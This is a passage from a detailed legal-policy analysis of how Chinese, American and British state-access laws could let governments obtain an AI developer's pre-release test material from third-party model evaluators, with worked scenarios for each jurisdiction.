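Some of the harshest critics of the opinion attach little importance to the statute. *Huawei - Taking a Fall, Hoping for a Call* quotes one of them, Donald Clarke, an American scholar of Chinese law, as saying that the government can put many pressures on a company besides prosecution and recognises no limits to its power. Sinopsis argues that Article 7 only put common practice into writing. It adds that Western officials cite the article partly because pointing to a published law is easier than explaining the Chinese political system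 or releasing classified evidence.

Australia avoided the problem when it advised its mobile networks on equipment suppliers. It warned them against companies "likely to be subject to extrajudicial directions from a foreign government", according to Tom's Hardware's *China Could Force Huawei to Hand Over Data, Say Experts*. That wording covers an informal telephone call as well as a statutory order. A developer with the same worry should cite the Chinese state's power over its companies instead of Article 7.

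The National Intelligence Law doesn't order people to steal secrets unasked, though the secrecy duty does make a tester's denials hard to verify. The Cipher Brief's *How China's Intelligence Law Backfired* (2024), an opinion piece, goes too far in concluding that foreigners should treat every Chinese citizen and company as a potential intelligence collector, because outsiders can't tell which ones the party has asked to spy. Treating all Chinese citizens alike would exclude many researchers who already work for Western developers and testers.

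### Evidence of use, and Beijing's reply

In March 2019 the lawyers Yang interviewed noted that no case had tested whether the law could make a company gather intelligence against its customers. A partner at a Chinese law firm knew of no company that had resisted such a demand in court and said that China "does not have such a litigation path". Yang found no public example of a company refusing Beijing's requests for data, other than by leaving the country. The absence of published cases is weak evidence that none exist, because Article 7 requires people to keep intelligence work secret.

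In a well-known case, Yahoo gave the authorities information about the emails of Shi Tao, a Chinese journalist who was sentenced to ten years in prison in 2005. That was 12 years before Article 7 existed, which supports the view that the authorities did not need it to get user data from companies.

There is more public evidence about related laws. A guide to Chinese security legislation by CNA (2023), an American research organisation, gives cases under four statutes, but none under the National Intelligence Law. In one, China detained a Japanese pharmaceutical executive in 2023 on suspicion of espionage. In another, the internet regulator asked Wind Information, the country's largest provider of financial data, to stop giving overseas customers information about who owns Chinese companies, and Wind complied. These cases show that officials use security laws against businesses, but none shows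 an agency ordering a company to hand over a foreign client's secrets.

The Chinese government rejects the broad reading. Vice-minister Zhang Yesui accepted in March 2019 that organisations and citizens must assist intelligence work, but said that China asks its companies to "strictly abide by local laws" when they operate abroad. In July 2025 Mao Ning, a foreign ministry spokeswoman, said that China had never required companies or individuals to collect or store data illegally, and never would, according to CCTV+'s *China guarantees legal data privacy protection* (2025). SIIS's *Lies and Truth about Data Security* (2021), a Shanghai think tank's rebuttal of the DHS advisory, accuses the American government of misinterpreting the law through "malicious extensions and subjective assumptions".

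A Chinese-owned tester in London could cite Zhang's statement when refusing an order that breaks British law. But the statement is policy, and a court or an intelligence officer need not follow it. Mao's assurance covers less, because the Chinese authorities would presumably regard a demand under Article 14 as legal.

### Laws with more specific powers

The National Intelligence Law is broad but vague. Several related laws define more clearly when they apply and what the penalties are, so a developer that reads the National Intelligence Law mainly for its Article 7 may overlook the provisions that officials are more likely to use.

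The Counter-Espionage Law, which the legislature revised in 2023, matters to a tester because it lets state security officers examine and take documents and data for counter-espionage work. They need approval only from the head of a state security office at city level or above. The 2014 version already forbade people to refuse information to espionage investigators, according to China Justice Observer's summary. Hoffman and Kania (2018), in *Huawei and the ambiguity of China's intelligence and counter-espionage laws*, quote a rule that treats refusing required help as an intention to obstruct. The rule covers counter-espionage, not intelligence work in general, but it suggests how officials might fill the gap that Tanner found in Article 28.

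Second, the law can restrict what the tester tells the developer. In China Daily's translation, *Counterespionage Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023), the revised definition of espionage includes illegally providing any document, data or material related to national security. Suppose a Chinese evaluator finds that an American model is unusually good at attacking software used in China's power grid. The evaluator might fear that reporting this abroad counts as espionage, and could leave it out. The developer would then have given access without getting the result it most needed.

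Article 35 of the Data Security Law of 2021 requires organisations and individuals to cooperate when the police or state security collect data to protect national security or investigate crime. The agency must follow a "strict" approval procedure, but no court takes part. An organisation that refuses faces a fine of up to 500,000 yuan (about $74,000). Article 35 fits a demand for test transcripts better than Article 7 of the National Intelligence Law does, because it expressly covers data and sets a penalty for refusing.

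In January 2025 China brought in more detailed regulations on network data. Geopolitechs' *China's New Data Security Regulation* (2024) reports that the final text dropped a draft provision on government agencies' authority to request data from technology platforms. This removed one explicit statement of the power, but Article 35 and the National Intelligence Law remain in force.

The Cybersecurity Law covers "network operators", which include anyone who owns or manages a network, so an evaluator with its own servers in China would almost certainly qualify. CSET's *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2026) translates the version in force since 1 January 2026. Article 30 requires operators to give technical support to the police and national security agencies for lawful work on national security and crime. Article 23 requires them to keep network logs for at least six months,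 so a Chinese tester could not promise to delete all records of a test the next day. The logs need not contain the model's answers, but they might show when the tester used a model and how heavily.

Under Article 32 of the same law, officials who obtain information while protecting cybersecurity may use it only for that purpose. This limit offers a developer little reassurance, since officials could describe studying a foreign model's hacking methods as cybersecurity work. It also doesn't clearly cover the help that operators give the security agencies under Article 30.

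### Reporting software flaws to the state

A tester may find flaws in the developer's own product, as the US government tester did with ChatGPT Agent, and a model under test may find flaws in other companies' software. Since September 2021, China has had rules on who must report such flaws to the state and how soon.

The strictest duty is on companies that supply network products in China, which must report a vulnerability in their products to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days of learning of it. ODNI warns that this may let the authorities exploit a flaw before the public knows about it. The two-day deadline does not apply to outside researchers, but the rules forbid researchers in China to disclose unpublished vulnerabilities to foreign organisations or individuals other than the product's supplier.

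A Chinese evaluator that found a bug in an American developer's software could therefore tell the developer, but not AISI or another foreign tester. If the developer supplies the product in China, it might then have to report the bug to the ministry within two days. A fix as quick as OpenAI's for ChatGPT Agent would meet that deadline, but if a flaw took weeks to repair, the ministry would learn of it while it could still be exploited.

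It isn't clear that a jailbreak counts as a vulnerability under these rules, which regulators wrote for ordinary hardware and software before chatbots were widespread. The rules are easier to apply when a model finds a bug in a router or an operating system. A developer could reduce the problem by having a Chinese tester run cyber exercises only on software with planted or already published flaws.

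### Three Chinese testers

Suppose an American developer receives requests from three testers. Each wants pre-release access through an API to a model with reduced safeguards.

If the tester is a Chinese state laboratory, a ministry that funds or directs it could ask its managers for the results without invoking any intelligence statute. Article 5 of the National Intelligence Law also already requires the relevant state organs to work closely with the intelligence agencies. The objection to such a laboratory is therefore the one that applies to any government tester, rather than the risk that the law would compel it to disclose results.

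The laws matter most for a private evaluator in Beijing. It may have no wish to help an intelligence agency, but the agency could demand its transcripts and the use of its access keys, and the evaluator could not safely warn the developer. Mannheimer Swartling concludes that the National Intelligence Law applies to all companies established in China, including those with foreign parents. An evaluator with only American shareholders would therefore still be covered, even if it satisfied every rule about Chinese ownership. This legal position is a reasonable ground for refusing the evaluator a model with reduced safeguards. It is a much weaker ground for refusing a test of a product that is already public, because the evaluator would hold little that the state couldn't get by opening an account.

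The third tester is a subsidiary of that Beijing evaluator, incorporated and staffed in London. The law firm Mannheimer Swartling identifies three ways the law could affect the subsidiary. China could claim jurisdiction over the whole corporate group, since nothing in the text rules that out. It could rely on the duties of any Chinese citizens on the subsidiary's staff. Or it could order the parent to instruct the subsidiary, or to replace its managers with people more likely to comply. The firm based this analysis on a literal reading of an English translation and on international law, and did not offer it as an opinion on how Chinese courts would rule.

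The parent's power over the subsidiary is the most serious of these, because the parent can use it regardless of who is right about jurisdiction. The subsidiary could keep its files and keys where the parent cannot open them, and British law might forbid it to hand them over, but the parent could still dismiss the directors. Replacing a board takes time and leaves a public record, so a developer that required notice of any change in management would have a chance to revoke the keys. The developer would probably get no warning if officials quietly approached an employee with family in China.

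The risk is smaller when the parent company is foreign and the subsidiary is Chinese. If a British evaluator has a subsidiary in Shanghai, the law covers the subsidiary but not the British parent, according to Mannheimer Swartling's analysis. The evaluator could take part in a sensitive test from London, as long as nobody in the Shanghai office can open the files.

Chinese law may also hinder a developer's own checks on any of these testers. Wind's decision to cut off overseas customers made Chinese ownership records harder to obtain. In April 2026, China added regulations on supply chain security and on what it considers improper foreign jurisdiction (China Kennisnetwerk, 2026). The first, Decree 834, restricts certain supply chain investigations, according to Morgan Lewis' *China's Counter-Sanctions Framework Raises More Questions for Multinational Companies* (2026). A detailed questionnaire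 about a tester's owners and government ties could conceivably fall under that restriction, so a developer should take Chinese legal advice before sending one.

### When the developer is Chinese

The Data Security Law can also stop a Chinese developer from cooperating with a foreign government. Under Article 36, nobody in China may give data stored there to a foreign judicial or law enforcement body without the approval of the Chinese authorities. They decide on requests under treaties or on the basis of equality and mutual benefit, and ODNI points out that they can refuse. A breach with serious consequences can bring a fine of up to 5 million yuan, about $735,000, and the loss of a business licence. The maximum fine is ten times the fine for refusing to give data to China's own agencies.

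AISI cannot compel access, so it seems not to count as a law enforcement body, and the article would not cover its requests. A regulator that can investigate and fine AI companies is more likely to count, because the Chinese term for law enforcement commonly includes administrative regulators. A cautious company might seek approval in either case, particularly if it expects the tester to share findings with other parts of government.

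Whether Article 36 applies also depends on where the data is stored. If a Chinese developer runs its model on servers in Singapore and lets a British tester send prompts there, it hands over nothing stored in China. A foreign tester can also download an open-weight model and examine it without the developer's help. Article 36 applies more clearly to material that the developer keeps in China, such as internal safety results, incident records, details of training and unreleased weights. A foreign authority may therefore be able to test what a Chinese model does, but not to get the records that would explain how the developer made it.

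Foreign courts don't always accept Chinese law as an excuse for withholding information. In *Cadence Design Systems v. Syntronic*, which Winston & Strawn's *Notes from the China Desk* covers, Chinese companies argued that China's Personal Information Protection Law prevented them from meeting their disclosure duties in an American lawsuit. The court ordered disclosure anyway in 2022. Beijing has since strengthened its legal position in such conflicts. Paul Hastings' *China Expands Legal Toolkit to Counter Foreign Extraterritorial Jurisdiction* notes that China's 2026 measures help the authorities respond to foreign investigations as well as to sanctions and export controls.

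Article 36 allows disclosure with approval, so a Chinese developer that cites it has not shown that cooperation is impossible. The foreign tester can ask which requested items are stored in China, why the developer regards the tester as a law enforcement body, and whether the developer has applied for approval.

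## United States: Section 702, the CLOUD Act and the government tester

To a developer in Paris or Seoul, METR and CAISI are foreign testers. A developer that refuses them access on legal grounds will probably cite Section 702 or the CLOUD Act, which are separate powers, though people often treat them as one. Intelligence agencies use Section 702 to collect the communications of foreigners abroad. The CLOUD Act extends warrants and orders that police and prosecutors could already obtain to data stored overseas. The most direct way to obtain an American evaluator's files is an ordinary subpoena, which gets far less attention than either statute.

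### From certification to directive

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) dates from 1978. Its ordinary procedure requires the government to show a judge probable cause that each target is a foreign power or an agent of one. In 2008 Congress added a quicker procedure for foreigners outside the United States. The Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025) describes how it works:

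1. The Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence write a certification, which sets out how agencies will choose targets, handle Americans' information and search what they collect.
2. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court reviews the certification and can approve it for up to a year. The court does not approve individual targets.
3. Agencies choose foreigners whom they reasonably believe to be abroad, in order to acquire foreign intelligence.
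4. The two officials direct electronic communication service providers to help collect the targets' communications.

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's declassified *Opinion and Order* (2022) quotes one such directive, which required a company, with its subsidiaries and employees, to provide "all information, facilities, or assistance necessary" and to protect the secrecy of the collection. The government would name the "selectors", typically email addresses or phone numbers, "from time to time". One directive can therefore cover many targets, and officials can add more without returning to the court.

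The company may ask the court to set the directive aside for breaking the rules of Section 702 or being otherwise unlawful. A judge who gives the petition a full review must rule within 30 days of receiving it. In the 2022 case, the company also asked to see more of the secret order behind the directive. The government supplied further parts of it, and the company won the case. But a foreign developer whose secrets are at stake receives no notice of the dispute between the company and the government and has no part in it.

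The definition of foreign intelligence is broad enough to include findings about AI models. It covers information about a foreign power or foreign territory that relates to American defence, security or foreign affairs. A report that a French model can break into well-guarded networks could plausibly qualify.

The limits on targeting matter more to an evaluator. The U.S. Code's *Additional Procedures Regarding Certain Persons Outside the United States* bars agencies from targeting an American anywhere or anyone known to be in the United States, and from targeting a foreigner as a pretext for reaching a particular person in the country. Agencies also may not deliberately collect messages that only mention a target, or messages between people who are all known to be in the United States. An evaluator incorporated in Boston generally counts as American, so its internal emails about a French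 model are off limits if its staff are all in Boston.

The French developer has no such protection. An agency can target its engineers in Paris and collect what they exchange with the evaluator. Prompts and answers could count as communications too, because the statutory definition of an electronic communication includes almost any transfer of data by wire. If the model runs on the developer's servers in France, each answer is arguably a message from a foreign target to Boston.

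Much of the exposure also depends on the developer's own suppliers. If its engineers use an American email or cloud service, the agency can send its directive there, no matter who tests the model. Turning away the Boston evaluator would protect only the material that the test creates. A developer that cites Section 702 should therefore be able to show that it keeps its sensitive correspondence off American services.

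### Whether an evaluator counts as a provider

The government can send a Section 702 directive only to an electronic communication service provider. The original definition covered telephone companies, services that let users send or receive messages, public cloud services, other communication companies with access to messages, and the staff of any of these. Testing AI models does not place an organization in any of these categories.

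However, an organisation can count as a provider because of a secondary activity. The 2022 opinion cites one decision that treated a cruise line as a provider because it gave passengers internet access, and another that treated Airbnb as one because its users could message each other. It also discusses the case of an organisation that claimed to provide a communication service to its own employees through its servers. An evaluator that runs its own mail server might be a provider on that theory.

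The same opinion limits the consequences, because the judge agreed with the unnamed company that the court should examine each of its services separately. The appeal court upheld the decision in 2023. According to *FISC-R Rules that Unnamed Company Is Not Subject to FISA Section 702* (2023), an article by the American law firm ZwillGen, the appeal court asked whether the specific service let users send or receive communications, and it read "access" to communications as technical access. On that approach, running a mail server could expose an evaluator's mail but would not by itself expose its test logs.

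Congress responded in April 2024 by widening the definition. The new clause adds any other service provider with access to equipment that carries or stores communications, or might. It exempts hotels, homes, community facilities and restaurants. Before the amendment passed, ZwillGen's *FISA 702 Reauthorization Amendments* (2024) warned that it would cover data centres and commercial landlords, and perhaps cleaning contractors with access to the equipment.

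Read literally, the clause covers an AI evaluator. The evaluator provides a service, its laptops and servers store communications, and no exemption applies. A court might still limit the clause to businesses connected with communications, but that reading would be hard to defend because Congress used "communication service provider" in the preceding clause and left out "communication" in the new one.

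In a letter endorsed by Garland (2024), then the Attorney General, the Justice Department promised to apply the new definition only to the type of company in the court case, although the text is broader, and to report any use to Congress every six months. The Congressional Record's *Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act Explanatory Statement* (2024) records the same intention by the Senate Intelligence Committee and describes the number of companies concerned as "extremely small". The type of company remains classified, but the letter refers to technology companies whose service foreigners use to communicate, a description that doesn't seem to fit an AI evaluator.

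The Biden administration's promise is weaker than a statutory limit because a later administration could drop it. The Senate committee also said it would work to narrow the definition in a later act, but the U.S. Code as printed in April 2026 still contained the 2024 wording. Goitein (2026), a critic of the programme, testified that agencies had repeatedly broken binding limits. From 2018 to 2024 the FBI needed a warrant to read Americans' data in certain criminal investigations, and it never complied. Those breaches concerned searches for Americans, so they are only indirect evidence of how an agency would treat a foreign company's secrets.

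A directive to an evaluator is therefore legally possible but unlikely. An agency seeking information about a French developer would have little reason to test the new clause on a small non-profit when it could send directives to the email and cloud companies that the original definition already covered.

### An expired law still in use

Section 702 expired in June 2026 (Michigan Public, *A key U.S. spy tool has lapsed*, 2026), but agencies still collect under it. Congress had extended the original deadline of 20 April twice, first to 30 April (CBS News, *Trump signs short-term FISA extension*) and then to 12 June (Congress, 2026). Democrats turned against a further extension after President Trump chose Bill Pulte, a mortgage official, to oversee the intelligence agencies (CBS News, *A key spy authority, Section 702, is expiring*, 2026).

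A transition rule keeps existing orders and directives in force until they expire, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026) explains. Lawmakers and their aides have said the court approved a one-year certification in March 2026, and Sledge (2026), in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, gives its last day as 17 March 2027. Until it ends, providers must still obey their directives, the government can still ask the court to enforce them, and providers keep their protection from lawsuits.

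If the current directives resemble the 2022 directive, agencies can presumably still add a French engineer's address to the list. It is less clear whether officials could now send a directive to an evaluator that had none before 12 June.

In late November Congress had still not renewed the law. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) reported a plan to attach a renewal to the annual defence bill before the new Congress met in January. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, wanted to act quickly because he expected "a very different 702" to emerge in 2027. Critics most want a warrant requirement for searching the collected data for information about Americans, but this would not help a foreign developer. A Senate bill would also narrow the definition of a provider, which matters more here because it could take evaluators out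 of the law's reach.

If no renewal passes by 17 March, the government will generally need a separate order for each target under the 1978 procedure. A private French company is not normally a foreign power or its agent, although one that the French state directs and controls could be. These orders can require help from any person the court specifies, so one could be addressed to an evaluator whether or not the evaluator is a provider. Two Republican committee chairs have urged the administration to draft an executive order, if necessary, to cover the gap.

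A developer planning a test for January 2027 should therefore treat Section 702 as if it were in force. If the test is planned for the summer, the developer should check the section's status again. Any refusal that relies on the section should have a review date.

### The CLOUD Act and the evaluator's host

The CLOUD Act grew out of a warrant that American investigators served on Microsoft in 2013 for a customer's emails stored in Dublin. Microsoft refused to produce them and won on appeal in 2016. In March 2018, while the case was before the Supreme Court, Congress passed the Act, which made the place of storage irrelevant to such warrants.

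The Act left the kinds of demand investigators can make unchanged. To read the content of stored files, they normally need a warrant, which requires a judge to find probable cause that the files contain evidence of a crime. The legal standard is lower for account details and some logs. An intelligence agency has no grounds for such a warrant if it only wants to know how capable a French model is. In a criminal case, however, a judge can also forbid the provider to tell its customer about the demand.

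The CLOUD Act applies to companies that offer communication services, or storage and computing, to the public. Amazon, Microsoft and Google clearly do. An evaluator that uses their machines to test models is a customer, so the Act gives investigators no new power over it. An evaluator that also sells a hosted testing platform might be covered, at least for the files its clients keep there.

The CLOUD Act does not require a provider to be able to decrypt its customers' data, so a host without the keys could supply only encrypted files and perhaps some account records.

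A provider has a special right to challenge a demand that conflicts with foreign law, but only if the customer is neither an American nor a US resident and the foreign country has a CLOUD Act agreement with the United States. Britain and Australia have agreements in force, but France does not. Even a French agreement would not help a French developer here, because the host's customer is the American evaluator. The host could still ask a court to respect French law under general legal principles, much as OVHcloud did unsuccessfully in Canada.

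The agreements also let British and Australian authorities send orders in serious criminal cases directly to American providers. These orders may not target Americans or people in the United States, so British police couldn't use one to get data from an American evaluator's account.

Justice Department guidance from 2017 advises prosecutors who want a business's cloud data to ask the business itself where that is practical and would not compromise the investigation. The guidance does not bind courts, but it makes a demand on the host less likely because many demands should go to the evaluator first.

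### Ordinary subpoenas

A federal prosecutor can send an evaluator a grand jury subpoena without a judge's prior approval. The subpoena covers documents the evaluator controls, including those stored abroad. Courts enforced such subpoenas for records in other countries long before the CLOUD Act. The evaluator can ask a judge to cancel or narrow a subpoena that is unreasonable or oppressive.

The recipient of a grand jury subpoena can normally talk about it, because the federal rule on grand jury secrecy does not bind witnesses. An evaluator that receives one could therefore warn a French developer the same day. If investigators fear that evidence will disappear, they may instead get a warrant to search the evaluator's office, and a warning would then come too late.

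Regulators and private litigants can also demand documents. An author who sues a French developer in an American court for copying books could subpoena the evaluator for transcripts in which the model reproduces them. The evaluator could ask the judge for a protective order limiting who sees the transcripts. The Commerce Department could also use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government collect information for studies of American industry. In 2024 the department proposed using this power to obtain safety test results from AI developers. The proposal did not cover evaluators, but the power is broad enough to include them.

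By contrast, two well-known national security powers are poorly suited to obtaining an evaluator's files. National security letters go mainly to communications and financial companies and do not cover the content of messages. For investigations opened since 2020, the FISA power to demand business records has covered only carriers, hotels, storage facilities and vehicle rental firms.

| Demand | Most likely recipient | Basis | Who approves it | Will the developer hear of it? |
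|---|---|---|---|---|
| Section 702 directive | Email or cloud company | Foreign intelligence about people abroad | A court for the yearly procedures, officials for each target | No |
| Warrant using the CLOUD Act rule | Cloud host | Evidence of a crime | A judge | Not if the judge orders secrecy |
| Grand jury subpoena | Evaluator | A criminal investigation | A prosecutor | Usually, if the evaluator passes on the news |
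| Civil subpoena | Evaluator | A lawsuit | A lawyer in the case, with a judge if the evaluator objects | Yes, in most cases |

A developer that cites the CLOUD Act as its reason for refusing an evaluator has therefore probably named the wrong law. It may instead be concerned about the evaluator's hosting provider or the ordinary power of American courts over American organisations. Of these, the evaluator can change only its hosting provider.

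### What European courts decided about American surveillance

European developers can cite *Schrems II*, a July 2020 judgment against Section 702 by the EU's Court of Justice. The case arose from complaints by the Austrian privacy campaigner Max Schrems, and the court struck down Privacy Shield, an arrangement under which companies sent personal data to the United States. It did so mainly because it found that American surveillance programmes were not limited to what was strictly necessary and that Europeans had no effective way to enforce their rights before an independent court. Companies could still transfer data under standard contracts, but they had to check the law of the destination country and stop if it undermined the protection those contracts promised.

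The United States responded with an executive order in October 2022 that restricted surveillance to listed purposes and led to a Data Protection Review Court, which hears complaints from Europeans. The European Commission approved a new data transfer arrangement, the Data Privacy Framework, in July 2023. Philippe Latombe, a French member of parliament, asked the EU's General Court to annul it, arguing that the review court was not independent and that American agencies collected data in bulk without prior approval from a judge.

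The General Court dismissed Latombe's case on 3 September 2025. It found enough safeguards for the review court's independence, and held that EU law did not require prior approval if judges could review the surveillance afterwards. It assessed American law as it stood in July 2023, so the ruling doesn't cover later events such as President Trump's removal of members of the civil liberties board that helps oversee the system. Latombe appealed to the Court of Justice in October 2025, and anyone relying on the ruling should check the appeal's status.

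Both judgments concern personal data. EU law gives people rights to privacy and to a remedy, and those rights can force a company to stop a transfer. A jailbreak method or a table of test scores is usually not information about an identifiable person. The names of the tester's staff, or a real customer's conversation used as a test prompt, would be personal data, but a developer can normally remove them before the test. No equivalent rule for non-personal data requires a French company to stop sending model outputs to Boston because of Section 702.

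The factual part of *Schrems II* is still somewhat relevant, because the judges examined how widely American agencies could collect foreigners' communications, and that breadth affects a company's secrets as well as a person's messages. The improvements that persuaded the General Court in 2025 are less useful to a developer. The review court hears complaints from individuals about their personal information, so a company can't complain there that an agency has taken its model's test results.

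The 2022 order protects companies in one way, by forbidding agencies to collect foreign trade secrets to give American businesses a commercial advantage. But it allows them to collect such information to protect national security, and officials could easily describe a model's hacking abilities as a national security concern. A president can also amend the order without Congress.

### CAISI and the rest of the government

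A developer that chooses CAISI as its American tester gives its material directly to the US government. CAISI signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024 and has since renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. Google, Microsoft and xAI signed their agreements in May 2026.

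By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, an announcement from its parent agency, NIST, adds that developers often supply models with reduced or no safeguards. Staff from across the government may take part in the tests, and they give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, an interagency group on AI and national security. Its founding members in 2024 included the National Security Agency (NSA), which also collects communications under Section 702.

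The agreements allow for classified testing, and Nextgov's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026) reported that the three companies' models would go through it. There is good reason for this, since a serious test of whether a model can help build a nuclear weapon may require secret questions. But if the results are classified, a foreign developer's engineers may have no right to read the full findings about their own model, while American officials with the right clearance can read them.

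According to NIST, the agreements should also give the government a clear understanding of "the state of international AI competition". An American company may see this as harmless or even helpful, but a French developer that gave CAISI the same access would be helping a foreign government assess its country's competitors. CAISI also belongs to the Commerce Department, which administers American export controls.

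Several laws help protect company secrets held by the government. The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for a federal employee to reveal confidential business information without legal authority, punishable by up to a year in prison and loss of the job. The Freedom of Information Act lets agencies withhold such information when people request government records. These laws protect French companies as well as American ones.

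The protections for a developer's information are much better at preventing leaks to competitors and the public than at keeping it within one agency. Sharing with another agency for official work is often lawful, and the CAISI agreements explicitly provide for it. A developer that wants tighter limits has to negotiate them. It could ask CAISI to name the agencies that will take part, to exclude business secrets from what it shares, and to promise an unclassified report. CAISI would probably not agree to withhold information about a serious threat from the NSA, and a developer that cannot accept this has a sound reason to refuse CAISI access to its models.

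### A French developer and a Boston evaluator

Suppose a French developer asks a private non-profit evaluator in Boston to test a model that is good at finding flaws in software. The test takes place over three weeks before release, with the safeguards off. The model runs on the developer's own servers near Lyon, and the evaluator reaches it through an API. The evaluator stores its transcripts with an American cloud company and, at the developer's request, uses the company's Paris data centre.

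American investigators can obtain the files even if they are stored in Paris. Suppose the FBI is investigating an attack on a hospital and finds signs that the attackers had a copy of the evaluator's jailbreak notes. With a judge's warrant, it can require the cloud company to produce the files, and the judge can order the company to keep the warrant secret. The EU's Data Act requires cloud companies to take measures against foreign governments' access to non-personal data held in the EU where that access would break EU or national law, so the company might face conflicting legal obligations. The French blocking statute is unlikely to settle the matter in an American court, because the Supreme Court decided in 1987, in a case about the aircraft maker Aérospatiale, that the statute did not prevent American judges from ordering disclosure.

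If only the evaluator has the encryption keys, the FBI has to approach the evaluator. It would probably serve a subpoena, and the developer would probably hear of it. So in a criminal case, who holds the keys affects the developer much more than the choice between Paris and Virginia.

The NSA may not target the evaluator, but it can target the engineers in France who receive the evaluator's reports. If those engineers use an American email service, a directive to that service would yield the reports and much else, including messages unrelated to the test. Moving the developer's mail to a French provider would close off that source, though copies in the evaluator's American mailbox might still be within reach.

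Unlike a record of the test, the access key opens the model itself. Section 702 is a power to collect communications, and it would be a stretch to read it as letting officials make the evaluator put new questions to a model in Lyon. A subpoena for documents doesn't do that either, although agents who seized a working computer might find the key on it. The developer can cancel the key as soon as it learns of a seizure, which the Beijing evaluator considered earlier could not safely have reported. Because the model runs on the developer's own servers, the developer can also see any unexpected use.

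American law gives an ordinary commercial developer good reason to ask the Boston evaluator to change how it stores transcripts, but little reason to refuse the evaluator altogether. The case for refusal is stronger if the French armed forces plan to use the model, because American agencies would then have a clearer intelligence interest and France would have more to lose from disclosure. Even then, the developer should first check its own email and cloud contracts. If its unreleased weights are already stored with an American cloud company that can read them, the transcripts in Paris are a minor part of its exposure.

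## United Kingdom: the Investigatory Powers Act and a tester inside government

Anyone who objects to a British tester on legal grounds will probably cite the Investigatory Powers Act 2016. This is the right law to examine for a private evaluator, because British officials need a legal power to make the evaluator hand anything over. But AISI is part of the government, so its staff can give information to the intelligence agencies without an order. For AISI, the most important law is section 19 of the *Counter-Terrorism Act 2008*.

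### Powers under the 2016 Act

For the Act's most intrusive powers, a Secretary of State usually decides whether a measure is necessary and proportionate, and a Judicial Commissioner (a serving or retired senior judge) then reviews that decision. The commissioner checks whether the minister's conclusions were lawful and reasonable but does not decide the matter afresh. In an urgent case, a minister can issue a warrant first, and a commissioner must review it within three working days.

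| Power | What it allows | Who must help | Who approves it | Secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted interception warrant | Reading the messages of a named person, organisation or address | Telecommunications and postal operators | Minister and commissioner | Revealing it is a crime, with up to five years in prison |
| Equipment interference warrant | Hacking computers or phones for files and messages | Telecommunications operators | Minister (a senior officer for the police) and commissioner | Revealing it is a crime, with up to five years in prison |
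| Technical capability notice | Making a company able to carry out later warrants | Telecommunications and postal operators, in Britain or abroad | Minister and commissioner | No disclosure without the minister's permission |
| National security notice | Ordering steps that a minister considers necessary for national security | Telecommunications operators in Britain | Minister and commissioner | No disclosure without the minister's permission |
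| Bulk warrant (intelligence agencies only) | Collecting communications, or records about them, in volume | Telecommunications operators | Minister and commissioner | Revealing it is a crime |

A British agency can get a warrant against an evaluator in London, whereas American agencies may not use Section 702 to target one in Boston. An interception warrant covers stored messages as well as those in transit, so it could yield reports that the evaluator emailed months earlier. Ministers can approve such a warrant to protect national security, to deal with serious crime, or to protect Britain's economic well-being where national security is also at stake. The economic ground covers only information about people outside the British Islands, which could include a foreign developer's staff.

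Bulk interception focuses on communications that people outside the British Islands send or receive. If an engineer in California writes to a London evaluator, an agency with a bulk warrant could collect the exchange and search for the engineer's address. As with Section 702, refusing the evaluator access would protect only that correspondence from collection.

*Part 9 Miscellaneous and general provisions* of the Act contains the rules on technical capability notices. A notice requires a company to maintain the means to obey warrants, but does not itself require the company to hand over data. Those means can include removing encryption applied by the company or on its behalf. If the developer encrypted the test files and kept the keys, the evaluator would seem to have no encryption of its own to remove.

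More troublingly, a national security notice could let officials use a tester's live access to a model. Through such a notice, a minister can order an operator to provide services that help an intelligence agency work "more securely or more effectively". Read literally, that wording could include running an agency's prompts on an unguarded model. The Act also treats whatever the notice requires as "lawful for all purposes", which would probably defeat a claim by the developer in a British court.

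A minister may not give a notice mainly to make an operator do something that needs a warrant. If a developer has allowed only testing, using its API for espionage might count as unauthorised access to a computer, and an agency would then generally need an equipment interference warrant. This argument against such a notice seems sound, but the developer would have no chance to make it, because an evaluator that received the notice could not tell the developer about it.

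### An evaluator as a telecommunications operator

The duties to assist fall on telecommunications operators, a term Parliament defined very widely. A telecommunication system is any system that exists to help transmit communications by electrical or electromagnetic energy, and communications include "data of any description". Anyone who controls such a system is an operator if any part of it is in the United Kingdom, even if they do not serve the public.

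Read literally, this covers an evaluator that runs its own office network or mail server in London. Its requests to a model in California, and the model's answers, are communications that pass over that network. An evaluator that keeps everything on a commercial cloud service has a better argument that it isn't covered, although it probably still controls the router in its office.

A court might prefer a narrower reading. Before giving a notice, a minister must consult the recipient and consider the likely number of users, the cost and the technical feasibility, which suit a phone company better than a research group of thirty people. But that provision makes the number of users a factor to consider and sets no minimum. A cautious developer should assume that a British evaluator is an operator, and ask how likely a minister is to use these powers on the evaluator rather than on its email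 host.

The definition probably covers many foreign developers too. A company that offers a chatbot to people in Britain manages and stores their messages, and the Act counts doing so as a telecommunications service. A minister could therefore give the developer itself a technical capability notice, even if it has never worked with a British tester.

### The 2024 amendments

Parliament amended the Act in April 2024. Under section 253 in an earlier version of the *Investigatory Powers Act 2016* (2016), a technical capability notice could only ensure that its recipient was able to assist. A minister can now give one company a notice to ensure that another company can assist as well. The definition of an operator also now includes a company whose system is entirely abroad, if someone else uses that system to serve people in Britain. This covers corporate groups in which a British subsidiary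 sells the service and a foreign parent runs the servers.

A company can ask the minister to review a notice and need not comply in the meantime, but under the amendments it may not change the systems concerned during the review in a way that would make it less able to assist. An evaluator disputing a notice probably could not move its transcripts to a system to which only the developer had the keys, so that arrangement protects the developer only if the two set it up before any notice arrives.

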